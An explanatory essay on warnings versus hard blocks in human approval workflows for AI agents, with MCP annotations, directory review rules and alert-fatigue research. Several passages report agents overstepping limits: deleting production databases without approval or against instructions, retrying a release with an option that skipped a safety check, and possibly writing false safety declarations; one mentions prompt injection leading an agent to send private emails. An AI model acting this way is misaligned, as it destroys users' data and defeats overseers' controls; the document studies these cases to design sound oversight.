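# Soft versus hard requirements in human approval workflows for AI systems

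## Approval steps, safety declarations and the difference between warning and refusing

An approval workflow is a process that holds a request until someone allows or denies it. Hospitals and software companies have long used such workflows, and they are now also a common way to control AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps and can run commands, edit files or send messages. The requester is the person or agent that asks for an action. The reviewer is the person who decides on it, or a program that decides on a person's behalf.

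Some workflows expect the requester to attach a safety declaration, a statement about the risk of the request, such as whether it deletes data or can be undone. If the declaration is missing under a soft requirement, the software shows a warning but still lets the request go ahead. Under a hard requirement, the software stops the request until the requester supplies the declaration or someone with authority grants an exception. People can ignore a warning but not a refusal, though a refusal also holds up harmless work, which a warning does not.

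### One request, from the agent to the database

Suppose a developer has asked an AI coding agent to tidy up a company's customer records. Partway through, the agent asks to remove a column of old phone numbers from the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent includes the command and a reason in its request but leaves blank the field for stating whether the change can be undone.

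Many actions never reach a reviewer. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one set of rules that blocks dangerous actions and another that lets low-risk actions through, so that a person reviews only the rest. Actions are sorted by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, also bases its rules on where the action happens. An agent may make changes freely in a development copy. A change in a staging copy, used for rehearsal, triggers a notification, and a change in production needs approval. The design blocks all deletions in production. The company in this example is less strict and lets a reviewer decide.

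In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system then saves the whole request, including its parameters and any risk assessment, and sends it to the designated reviewer. It suspends that chain of work, though the agent can continue with other tasks. If the reviewer approves, the system resumes the saved request exactly where it stopped, so nothing can change in between. If the reviewer rejects it, the agent receives the reason. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* adds that an approval should cover one exact command and expire, which prevents the agent from reusing it for a different deletion. In that paper's design, the reviewer also sees a dry run, a preview of what the command would change.

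A reviewer may have more choices than yes or no. *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), from the database company PostgresAI, proposes a design in which the reviewer, itself an AI model, can also send a change request back for more work. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, a person can either confirm an action or take control and alter its parameters first, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

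The empty field matters because the reviewer often cannot tell from a command whether its effects are permanent. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to Railway, which hosted the data, customers who deleted a storage volume from its web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The agent used Railway's programming interface instead, where the same deletion took effect at once and the customer could not undo it. Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

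No safety declaration would have helped PocketOS, because the agent never asked anyone for approval. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent the command directly. Telling an agent to wait for approval is not enough either. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Soft and hard requirements both work only where software holds the request and the agent has no other route to the database.

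A developer cannot rely on checking the agent's code afterwards, because a deletion may leave no trace in it. For this reason, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) treats code review and action approval as separate tasks. Its survey suggests that people who are careful about one are often less careful about the other.

### Overrides, false alarms and base rates

Suppose the company has a soft requirement, and the reviewer sees a warning that the agent has not stated whether the change can be undone. If the reviewer approves the change anyway, that is an override, a decision to go ahead despite a warning or a block. It may well be the right decision, since the column could be empty or the reviewer might know that a backup finished an hour ago. The warning was then a false alarm, a warning about a harmless request. If the software had blocked the same request,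 that would have been a wrongful refusal.

How many false alarms a rule produces depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful before anyone considers a warning. Take 1,000 database requests, of which 10 would do lasting damage. The base rate is 1%. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 arrive without a declaration, and that 6 of the harmful ones are among them. A warning on every missing declaration then gives 6 useful warnings and 194 false alarms. (These figures are invented.)

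Suppose the reviewer overrides 190 of the 200 warnings, an override rate of 95%, and stops the other 10 requests. Those 10 could include all 6 of the flagged harmful requests or none of them. If the reviewer stops nothing else, the catch rate (the share of all harmful requests that the reviewer stops) could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, so the override rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

A long run of false alarms also affects reviewers, because people who receive many warnings, most of them unimportant, pay less attention to them. This is called alert fatigue, and it is well known in hospitals. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where alerts interrupted users on the inpatient wards 53,106 times a month, taking up about 71 hours of staff time. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing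 and Patient Outcomes* cites figures showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic describes the same problem among users of its coding agent, Claude Code, and calls it "approval fatigue".

### Degrees of strictness

Warnings and refusals both come in several forms. The table shows six ways of handling the request to delete the phone numbers, from most lenient to strictest.

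| Degree | What happens when the field is empty | Who can let the request through as it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | The software records the gap and shows the reviewer nothing | The reviewer, who may not notice the gap |
| Passive notice | A line on the approval screen mentions the gap | The reviewer, with no extra step |
| Warning to dismiss | A box covers the screen until the reviewer closes it | The reviewer, with one more click |
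| Warning that demands a reason | The reviewer must write why the change is acceptable anyway | The reviewer, with a written reason |
| Block that a third party can lift | The reviewer cannot approve the request | A database administrator, say |
| Absolute refusal | The request goes back to the agent | Nobody |

"Soft" and "hard" are the two ends of this range, and the practical dividing line is between demanding a reason and blocking the request. A reviewer acting alone can approve a request with a missing declaration at any level above that line in the table, but not below it. Logging alone is not really a requirement yet, since it neither warns nor stops anyone, but it lets a company see what a rule would do before enforcing it.

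Most of these degrees exist in commercial software. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* defines three settings for Sentinel, the company's tool for checking changes to computer infrastructure. An "advisory" policy is allowed to fail, and the software then shows a warning or just writes a log entry. A "soft mandatory" policy must pass unless someone overrides it, which in HashiCorp's cloud product requires a specific permission. A "hard mandatory" policy must pass, and the only way around it is to remove the policy. Despite its name, "soft mandatory" is a hard requirement by the definitions used here, because it stops the request until someone with authority steps in.

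These products less often require reviewers to give a reason. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes a similar step for high-stakes moments, prompting reviewers to say what assumption their approval rests on.

Absolute refusals usually have limits too. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a program, instead of the user, checks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions this program should never approve, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company. A user who still wants the action can leave automatic mode or run the command by hand. Technical faults can also weaken a block. The experimental system in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) checks each action with small programs that allow or reject it. If one of these programs crashes, the action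 goes ahead. This is meant to avoid blocking good requests by accident.

Refusing a request because its declaration is missing is also different from banning the action. Even under the strictest setting in the table, the agent can fill in the field and ask again, and the reviewer may then approve deleting the column. Writers on AI agents do not always distinguish the two. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), a "hard" rule either blocks an action or passes it to a human, so rewriting a project's version history falls under a hard rule even though a person can approve it. A "soft" rule produces a risk signal, for example about trades in volatile stocks, which the system weighs along with the context.

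### What hospitals mean by a "hard stop"

Much of the older evidence on warnings and blocks comes from the software that doctors use to order drugs and tests. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, use "soft stop" for an alert that the user usually only has to acknowledge. They use "hard stop" for a true block, which prevents a dangerous order or allows it only after a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist.

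Others use "hard stop" for a much weaker requirement. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* (Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an alert that the prescriber must answer to continue. The researchers interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers about a state law that limits first opioid prescriptions to five days for acute pain and seven after surgery. One prescriber described a box that asked whether the order complied with the law, and said that clicking either yes or no let them continue. Another said the system rejected any order over the legal limit. Administrators switched between "alert", "soft stop" and similar terms, and many of the changes they presented as reminders were actually hard stops.

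*Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found the same split in published research, where one "hard stop" interrupted the user and another restricted what the user could order. A good result from a forced click is evidence about warnings, but only weak evidence for refusing requests, even if the study calls it a "hard stop".

### What carries over to AI agents

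Hospital systems are still worth studying because they pose the same choice. When the software detects a possible problem with a doctor's order, the hospital can have it either warn the doctor or block the order. The software records what the doctor does next, and hospitals have tested both approaches on real orders. Web browsers offer a similar comparison with far more users. When a browser cannot confirm a website's identity, it shows a full-page warning. Users can often click through the warning, but for some sites the browser doesn't let them continue.

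One difference is who receives the warning. A doctor who overrides a drug alert has usually written the order and knows something about the patient. In the database example, the developer set the task, but the agent wrote the command, and the developer may never have looked at the phone-number column. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who use agents must pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. Override rates from medicine could therefore mislead in either direction, since a doctor's override may reflect knowledge that the reviewer of an agent's request lacks.

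Agents also produce requests much faster than people do. According to Anthropic, developers using Claude Code have to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day in response to permission prompts. That may be close to the number of alerts in a busy hospital, where critical care patients generate roughly 100 a day. But an agent can make its next request within seconds, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents generate actions and output faster than users can meaningfully review them.

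Hard requirements are easier to justify for AI agents than for doctors, mainly because the requester is a program. Refusing a doctor's order takes up the doctor's time and can harm the patient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert close to a hard stop that led to clinically important delays in treatment. An agent can complete a form without getting tired or annoyed. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a wrongful refusal typically leads to one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to a human.

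An agent that is refused may retry in a way that defeats the purpose of the check. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent's software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. An agent could just as easily write "can be undone" in the empty field because the form requires an answer. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its checking program to prevent the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. In PostgresAI's design, the agent first tests a change on a copy of the database, so the reviewer can compare the test results with the agent's account.

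## What a safety declaration says, and what happens when it is missing

The most widely used safety declarations for AI agents are the tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents call outside tools. A company that wants agents to use its database runs an MCP server, which offers a list of tools, such as one that runs a query. The application that runs the agent, called the client, fetches this list and calls tools from it. Each tool has a name, a schema listing its inputs, and usually a description. It can also have annotations about its risk.

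### Four hints and their defaults

The protocol has had four risk annotations since March 2025. Each is either true or false, and all four have "hint" in their names.

| Hint | What "true" means | Value when the hint is absent |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite data, not only add to it | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
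| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside parties, such as public websites | True |

A client that follows these deliberately cautious defaults treats an unlabeled tool as one that may destroy data, do further damage if the agent repeats the call, and bring in content from strangers.

Annotations remain optional in the July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, making them optional made it easier for developers to start writing servers. When annotations first came up for review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, questioned their value, asking how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. Under the compromise, every annotation is a hint that clients must distrust by default,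 and each client decides how much weight to give it.

The same standard is much stricter about some technical details. A developer can have one of a tool's inputs copied into the header of a web request, which helps network equipment route the request. If the developer writes this setting incorrectly, a client that connects over the web must drop the tool from its list. Software can check whether a header name is well formed, but it can't verify from a label that a tool doesn't change data, which may be part of the reason the safety fields stayed soft.

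By March 2026, many servers had no annotations, and clients varied in how strictly they applied the cautious defaults, according to the Model Context Protocol post, which gives no figures for either. Where a client ignores the defaults, a missing annotation has no consequences for the developer and gives the user no protection. Clients mostly used annotations to decide whether to ask for confirmation at all. None showed them in the approval prompt, so a reviewer could not see there whether a tool's developer had declared it destructive or declared nothing.

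MCP annotations also describe a tool, not a particular request. A tool that can run any database command has the same label whether it is counting customers or deleting their phone numbers. The label has to cover the worst case, so a client that relies on it will ask for confirmation before running either command. A group of companies that build MCP software is discussing whether some annotations should depend on the individual call.

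The risk of a tool also depends on what else the agent can use, so a label on a single tool can't fully describe its risk. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless on its own. But if the agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can plant instructions in a page that lead the agent to find private emails and send them out.

### Compulsory at the directory

The same hints become a hard requirement when a developer wants to list a tool in a public directory. Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to have a title and the applicable hint, either readOnlyHint for tools that only read or destructiveHint for tools that modify or delete data. It also rejects any single tool that can both read and write through a general-purpose web request. The developer has to split such a tool, even if its description explains which uses are safe and which are unsafe. Splitting the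 tool partly solves the problem of one label covering very different requests.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, requires developers to declare more. Under its *Plugin guidelines*, they must set every hint except idempotentHint, three of the four, to an explicit true or false for each tool. The guidelines also define "destructive" more broadly than the protocol does, to include irreversible messages and transactions. A developer cannot set destructiveHint to false merely because users can undo the action.

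In spring 2026, OpenAI staff announced in *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup* that the submission form would also require a written explanation of the annotations. The current guidelines no longer include this requirement, but OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* still describes what a justification should contain. It also explains that a justification cannot override the label, so calling a tool "functionally read-only" in the form has no effect if the server declares that the tool is not read-only.

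Neither company relies on people alone to check submissions. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automatic checks for plugins. Developers must fix setup and validation errors before they can submit, but they can send other findings to the review team. After publication, OpenAI scans the server every day. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes, and when a developer changes a tool's description or labels, the old version stays live until the change passes. An unfinished check does not count as a pass, whereas in *Reason Less, Verify More* a crashed check lets the action go ahead.

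Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it under a "Community" label. It may then choose some of the more useful tools for a "Verified" review, in which reviewers test how they work. A Community tool must have the same hints as a Verified one, but it may be listed without a person having tried it.

These requirements have gaps that the protocol does not close. OpenAI's rules cover its public directory, so a company that connects its own private server does not go through that review. Even for listed tools, OpenAI stores the description and labels but not the server's code, and changes to the code take effect before any scan. A tool could pass review as read-only and later start deleting records with its label unchanged.

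### Hints and contracts

The March post on the Model Context Protocol blog distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. If a safety measure works only when the declaration is true, the post recommends building it into the permission system, the network or the environment where the agent runs.

Suppose the company with the customer database labels its query tool read-only. If the label is wrong, the deletion goes through, perhaps without an approval prompt. If the company instead gave the agent a database account without permission to change data, the database would reject the deletion regardless of the label.

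OpenAI's form can ensure that every listed tool has three answers, but not that the answers are correct, so the annotations are still only hints even though they are compulsory. The OpenAI guidelines state that annotations "do not grant permission" and do not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations.

Requiring a declaration may even encourage false ones if one answer is more convenient. In Claude, read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, so a developer who wants fewer interruptions for users has a reason to label a tool read-only even when it isn't. Anthropic and OpenAI both require labels to match behavior, but enforcing this depends on someone noticing when they don't.

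Cautious defaults offer some protection against this. The protocol's documentation for programmers advises clients never to base decisions on annotations from untrusted servers (Model Context Protocol). A client that follows both the advice and the defaults will treat an untrusted server's tool as destructive whether the server labels it destructive, labels it read-only or doesn't label it at all. This disadvantages honest developers of harmless tools, whose users see prompts they don't need.

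### Missing, incomplete, false and unverifiable declarations

A missing declaration is the easiest fault to detect, but software may report a declaration as missing when a person could easily find it. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a developer complained that OpenAI's form kept showing the three hints as required even though every tool had them. The developer had put them one level too deep in the data, where the form did not recognize them. A useful error message would name the field and show where it belongs.

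When a declaration is incomplete, the protocol fills the gaps with defaults, so a tool that declares only that it stays within a closed system still counts as destructive, but OpenAI's directory rejects it. In replies to the spring 2026 announcement, developers objected that the rejection emails did not identify the faulty tool. One had been rejected four times, after waiting one to two weeks each time. The current submission site lists the affected tools and what is wrong with each.

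Checking for missing declarations will not catch a false one. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, Hyunje_kim described a rejection for labels that did not match a tool's behavior. The developer concluded that the cause was a tool labeled read-only that created a session on the company's server. This looks like an honest mistake, and the definitions make such mistakes likely. In the same discussion, someone apparently from OpenAI conceded that openWorldHint was not well defined and explained that it covers effects other people can see. OpenAI's current guidelines also apply it to a read-only web search, which has no such effects.

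An honest mistake calls for a correction and perhaps a clearer question. Deliberate lying is a reason to stop trusting the source altogether, including its other declarations. Asking for the declaration again, without comparing it with what the tool does, doesn't help in either case.

Recipients cannot verify some declarations. A client that connects to a stranger's server receives the label and the results, but cannot inspect the code that produces those results. The declaration may be true, and rejecting it as false would be unfair to the developer, but it does not justify relaxing the client's safeguards. The client can limit what the tool can reach, or leave the decision to a reviewer who knows that nobody has checked the claim.

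### Three ways to handle an absent answer

The simplest response to a missing label is to assume the tool is unsafe, as the MCP defaults do. This needs no extra information and works even if the developer has abandoned the tool. It also gives developers a reason to add labels, since an accurate read-only label can spare their users prompts. But an unlabeled search tool and an unlabeled deletion tool then look the same to the reviewer. If most tools lack labels, most prompts will be false alarms.

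Software can also infer what a tool can do from other data. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server. A language model reads each tool's name, description and input schema, then labels what the tool can do, such as read, delete, send or spend. The program applies the user's rules to those labels.

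To measure accuracy, Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and selected 120, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labeled each tool independently. Yan used 20 of the labeled tools to refine the model's instructions and tested the model on the other 100. It chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the test tools. It matched them on the main action for 90.0%, ignoring missing or extra secondary labels.

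Simpler methods did worse. Across all 120 tools, searching the names and descriptions for words such as "delete" found the main action 78.3% of the time, against 90.0% for the language model. On the full set of labels the gap was much wider, at 43.3% against 72.5%. (The model's figures here include the 20 tools used to refine it.)

For safety, the kind of error matters more than the overall score. Yan simulated rules that banned one type of action, such as deletion. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools of the banned type and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person raised needless interruptions to 7% and reduced misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

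The model was also inconsistent on hard cases. Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult tools, and it gave five of them different action labels across runs. It labeled ten clear tools the same way every time.

Suppose a company has 100 unlabeled tools, of which 30 can delete data. A system that treats every unlabeled tool as dangerous would flag all 100, including the 70 that cannot delete anything. Inference would wrongly flag about 3 of those 70 and miss about 4 of the other 30, based on the error rates in Yan's simulation, which are averages over several types of action. That may be accurate enough for sorting tools or choosing which to examine first, but not if one missed tool could destroy the customer database. Yan concludes that the method is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

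The test may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because the people who set the correct answers saw only the names, descriptions and schemas that the model saw. Nobody ran the tools, so a model could agree with people perfectly and still be wrong about a tool whose description leaves out what it does. Yan also did not test descriptions written to mislead.

The remaining option is to send the request back, which makes the declaration a hard requirement. In Model Context Protocol, a server could do this by answering the tool call with an "input required" result, which contains a short form with the required fields marked. The client then repeats the call with the answers attached. The standard's example asks for a username, but a database server could use the same kind of form to ask whether a change can be undone.

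Sending a request back works best if the requester can find the answer and the refusal explains what to supply. The standard distinguishes errors in the structure of a request, which a model is less likely to fix, from errors with specific feedback, such as a message that a departure date must be in the future. It recommends passing the second kind to the model so that it can correct the request and retry. An agent can do this in seconds, while a developer whose submission is rejected may wait weeks for the next decision. If the tool's developer has disappeared, there may be nobody who can answer, and the client again has to assume the worst or infer the answer.

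### Declarations about whole models

AI companies also use safety declarations for decisions about entire models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's first guidelines for AI cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

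OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out three stages in a model's life. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behavior. In external deployment, it adds protections against misuse by the public. A company could treat each move to the next stage as a request in an approval workflow and attach a safety case as the declaration.

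A safety case is much harder to check than a true-or-false label. Software can confirm that a document exists and has all its sections, but someone has to judge whether the argument holds. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity. A company could therefore enforce a hard requirement to submit a safety case long before anyone agrees on what makes one good enough.

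### The database request on a short form

Deleting a column of phone numbers does not need a safety case, and five questions might be enough. Four are based on the MCP hints, and the fifth is whether the company can undo the change. MCP has no separate hint for this, and a destructive change may or may not be reversible. At Railway, the same deletion was reversible from the dashboard but not through the programming interface.

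| Question | The agent's answer | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the command change data? | Yes | Read the command |
| Does it delete or overwrite anything? | Yes, one column | Read the command |
| Is it safe to run twice? | Yes, a second run only produces an error | Run it twice on a copy |
| Does it affect anything outside the database? | No | Search for other programs that use the column |
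| Can the company undo it, and how? | (blank) | Find the backup and restore it on a test machine |

Each question should lead to some action. The Model Context Protocol post recounts how Jonathan Hefner, who helps maintain the protocol, applied this test to a proposal for new MCP annotations. He objected that it was unclear how a client would behave differently because of them. In the database example, the company could use the third answer to decide whether the agent may retry after a lost connection. If nothing depends on that answer, the company should drop the question.

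A language model can't infer the missing information from the command, which shows that a column will be deleted but not whether a backup exists. It makes more sense for the software to send the request back to the agent first than to assume the change is permanent and pass the request to the reviewer with a warning. The agent may be able to look up the backup, and a retry takes very little effort.

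Suppose the agent answers "yes". This fills the field but is incomplete because it does not explain how. The form could prevent this by requiring the name and time of a backup. If the agent then names last night's backup, software can confirm that the file exists. The answer may still be false, for instance if the backup left out the customer table, and only a trial restore would reveal that.

The claim that nothing outside the database depends on the column is harder to check. A search of the company's code would find most programs that use the phone numbers, but it might miss a spreadsheet that someone in sales refreshes each month. The form should accept "unknown" here, because having to choose yes or no would push the agent to guess. The company can also reduce the harm from a wrong answer by renaming the column and deleting it a month later, which gives the spreadsheet's owner time to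 report a problem.

"Unknown" should also be an acceptable answer when the agent is asked whether the change can be undone, as long as it doesn't count as "yes". The request would then go to the reviewer as a permanent deletion, with a warning that the agent looked for a backup and could not find one. This warning is more useful than a notice about an empty field.

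## How people respond to warnings that keep coming

Even a specific, accurate warning can lose its effect if the reviewer sees it often enough. Suppose the company with the customer database keeps its soft requirement, and a few months later the reviewer is approving nearly everything within seconds. People usually call this alert fatigue, but the behavior can have several causes that need different remedies.

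| Cause | Why the reviewer lets a harmful request through | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The warning looks the same every time, and the reviewer no longer takes it in | A break from the warning, or a new appearance |
| "Cry wolf" effect | The reviewer has learned that the warning is usually wrong | Fewer false alarms |
| Rare targets | Harmful requests are so uncommon that the reviewer expects not to find one | Regular exposure to harmful examples |
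| Workload | The reviewer has too little time for each request | Fewer requests, or more reviewers |

### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps repeating without consequence. It can happen even if every warning is correct.

Brain imaging shows how quickly people start to get used to repeated warnings. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a security warning, and kept falling after that. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020), 22 people saw a set of security warnings and ordinary software screenshots six times each. Their brain response declined fairly steadily across the six showings. Some brain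 regions, including one linked to the anticipation of bad events, responded more strongly to the warnings than to the screenshots, but the response there faded about as fast for both, so people apparently get used to warnings much as they do to ordinary screenshots.

People also spend less time on a message they have seen before. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, cites an experiment in which the time fell from about 15 seconds to 2 over three exposures. Much of that drop is sensible, since people don't need to reread a message they already know. Reading less becomes a problem when the text changes and the reader doesn't notice.

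The most thorough study of habituation to warnings is *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, from 2018. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues first scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. On average, their eyes came to rest on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

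A person lying in a scanner has no real decision to make, so the researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. Students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Each download brought up a list of the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. The instructions also warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

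At the start, the 102 students in the analysis refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. After three weeks, they refused 64%. The rate fell more among students whose warning always looked the same, ending at 55%, than among those whose warning kept changing its appearance, ending at 76%.

The 21-point gap between the groups is good evidence of habituation. Workload can't explain the results, because the students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. False alarms can't explain the gap, because both groups saw the same kind of mix, in which about 37% of all warnings listed a forbidden permission. The smaller drop among students with changing warnings may have other causes. For example, nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, which gave all the students a reason to relax.

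### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

A reviewer can read a warning with full attention and still dismiss it because the last fifty were wrong, just as the villagers heard the boy who cried wolf but no longer believed him. Changing the warning's color or layout would do little to restore the reviewer's trust.

Hospital drug alerts provide some of the largest records of people dismissing warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, a range that is often quoted. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cite a similar range of 44% to 97% for drug allergy alerts. At their hospital in Alabama, the software produced 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them.

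Most of those alerts were probably unnecessary. Only 9.7% involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Patients who took it after that can probably tolerate it, although the researchers inferred this from the records and did not check whether they had reacted.

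Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts about drugs the patient had taken before and 98.8% of the others. The gap should have been larger if they had weighed each alert separately. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis, they overrode 98.5%. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it, such as the default option.

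People who have learned that an alert is nearly always wrong, and no longer look for exceptions, would respond this way. But the response would also fit habituation, because the same alerts kept appearing, about 11 per patient on average. A hospital could distinguish distrust from habituation by removing many of the false alarms without changing how the remaining alerts look. If prescribers then took the remaining alerts more seriously, distrust was probably part of the problem. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could potentially drop 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

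The same experiment would be easy to run in an approval workflow. In the database example, 194 of the 200 warnings were false alarms. The company could stop warning about commands that only read data, keep the warning's wording and appearance the same, and see whether the reviewer catches more of the harmful requests.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare things when there are no warnings at all. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The reviewer in the database example is in a similar position, because 1% of the requests would do lasting damage. But reading a command differs from searching an image, so these percentages may not apply to the reviewer.

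People may simply answer too fast. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of images with a tool | Missed, no corrections possible | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

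Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which the person noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". In an approval workflow, a short delay between the click and the action might catch such mistakes.

A later experiment suggests that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. According to WBUR (2011), researchers slipped 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, into radiologists' normal work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that rarity would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with under three seconds per image in the earlier experiment.

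The evidence suggests that people need more convincing before they report a rare target, rather than that rare targets are harder to recognize. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to answer "present", by an average of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower.

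The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A reviewer who watches one approved change after another run without trouble gets similar feedback.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when it rarely appears. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about screening baggage. Players had to look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 27% of these, but 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who regularly stops careless deletions might still approve a request to switch off the backups if such a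 request comes only once a year.

### Too much work, or too little to do

A reviewer who gets 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, or 29 seconds if there are 1,000. If checking whether a backup exists takes three minutes, the reviewer can't do it for every request, however attentive they are.

The effect of volume alone is harder to show, since a busy system usually produces more repetition and more false alarms too. Vance and colleagues describe a 2014 online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others, which showed people the same message at four frequencies and then changed it. The more frequent displays cut the share of people who noticed the change immediately to about a third. Volume clearly affected attention, but probably more through habituation than through a lack of time.

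Having little to do can also be a problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches each. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. People missed more targets when their minds wandered, and the increase was larger in the group whose targets were rare.

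In several of the statistical comparisons, mind wandering alone explained the misses just as well as mind wandering and rarity together. But the margins were small, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too. The people in the study searched for a simple letter shape, so nobody knows yet how far the result applies to harder material such as luggage scans, let alone database commands.

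These findings suggest that hiring a second reviewer may not be enough. Splitting the requests between two people gives each person twice as long per request, but each still sees a long series of harmless requests and may see only half as many harmful ones.

### Is it rational to ignore poor warnings?

People may also have good reason to ignore a warning. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that rejecting security advice is often economically reasonable, because following it takes everyone time and effort, while only a few would have suffered the attack.

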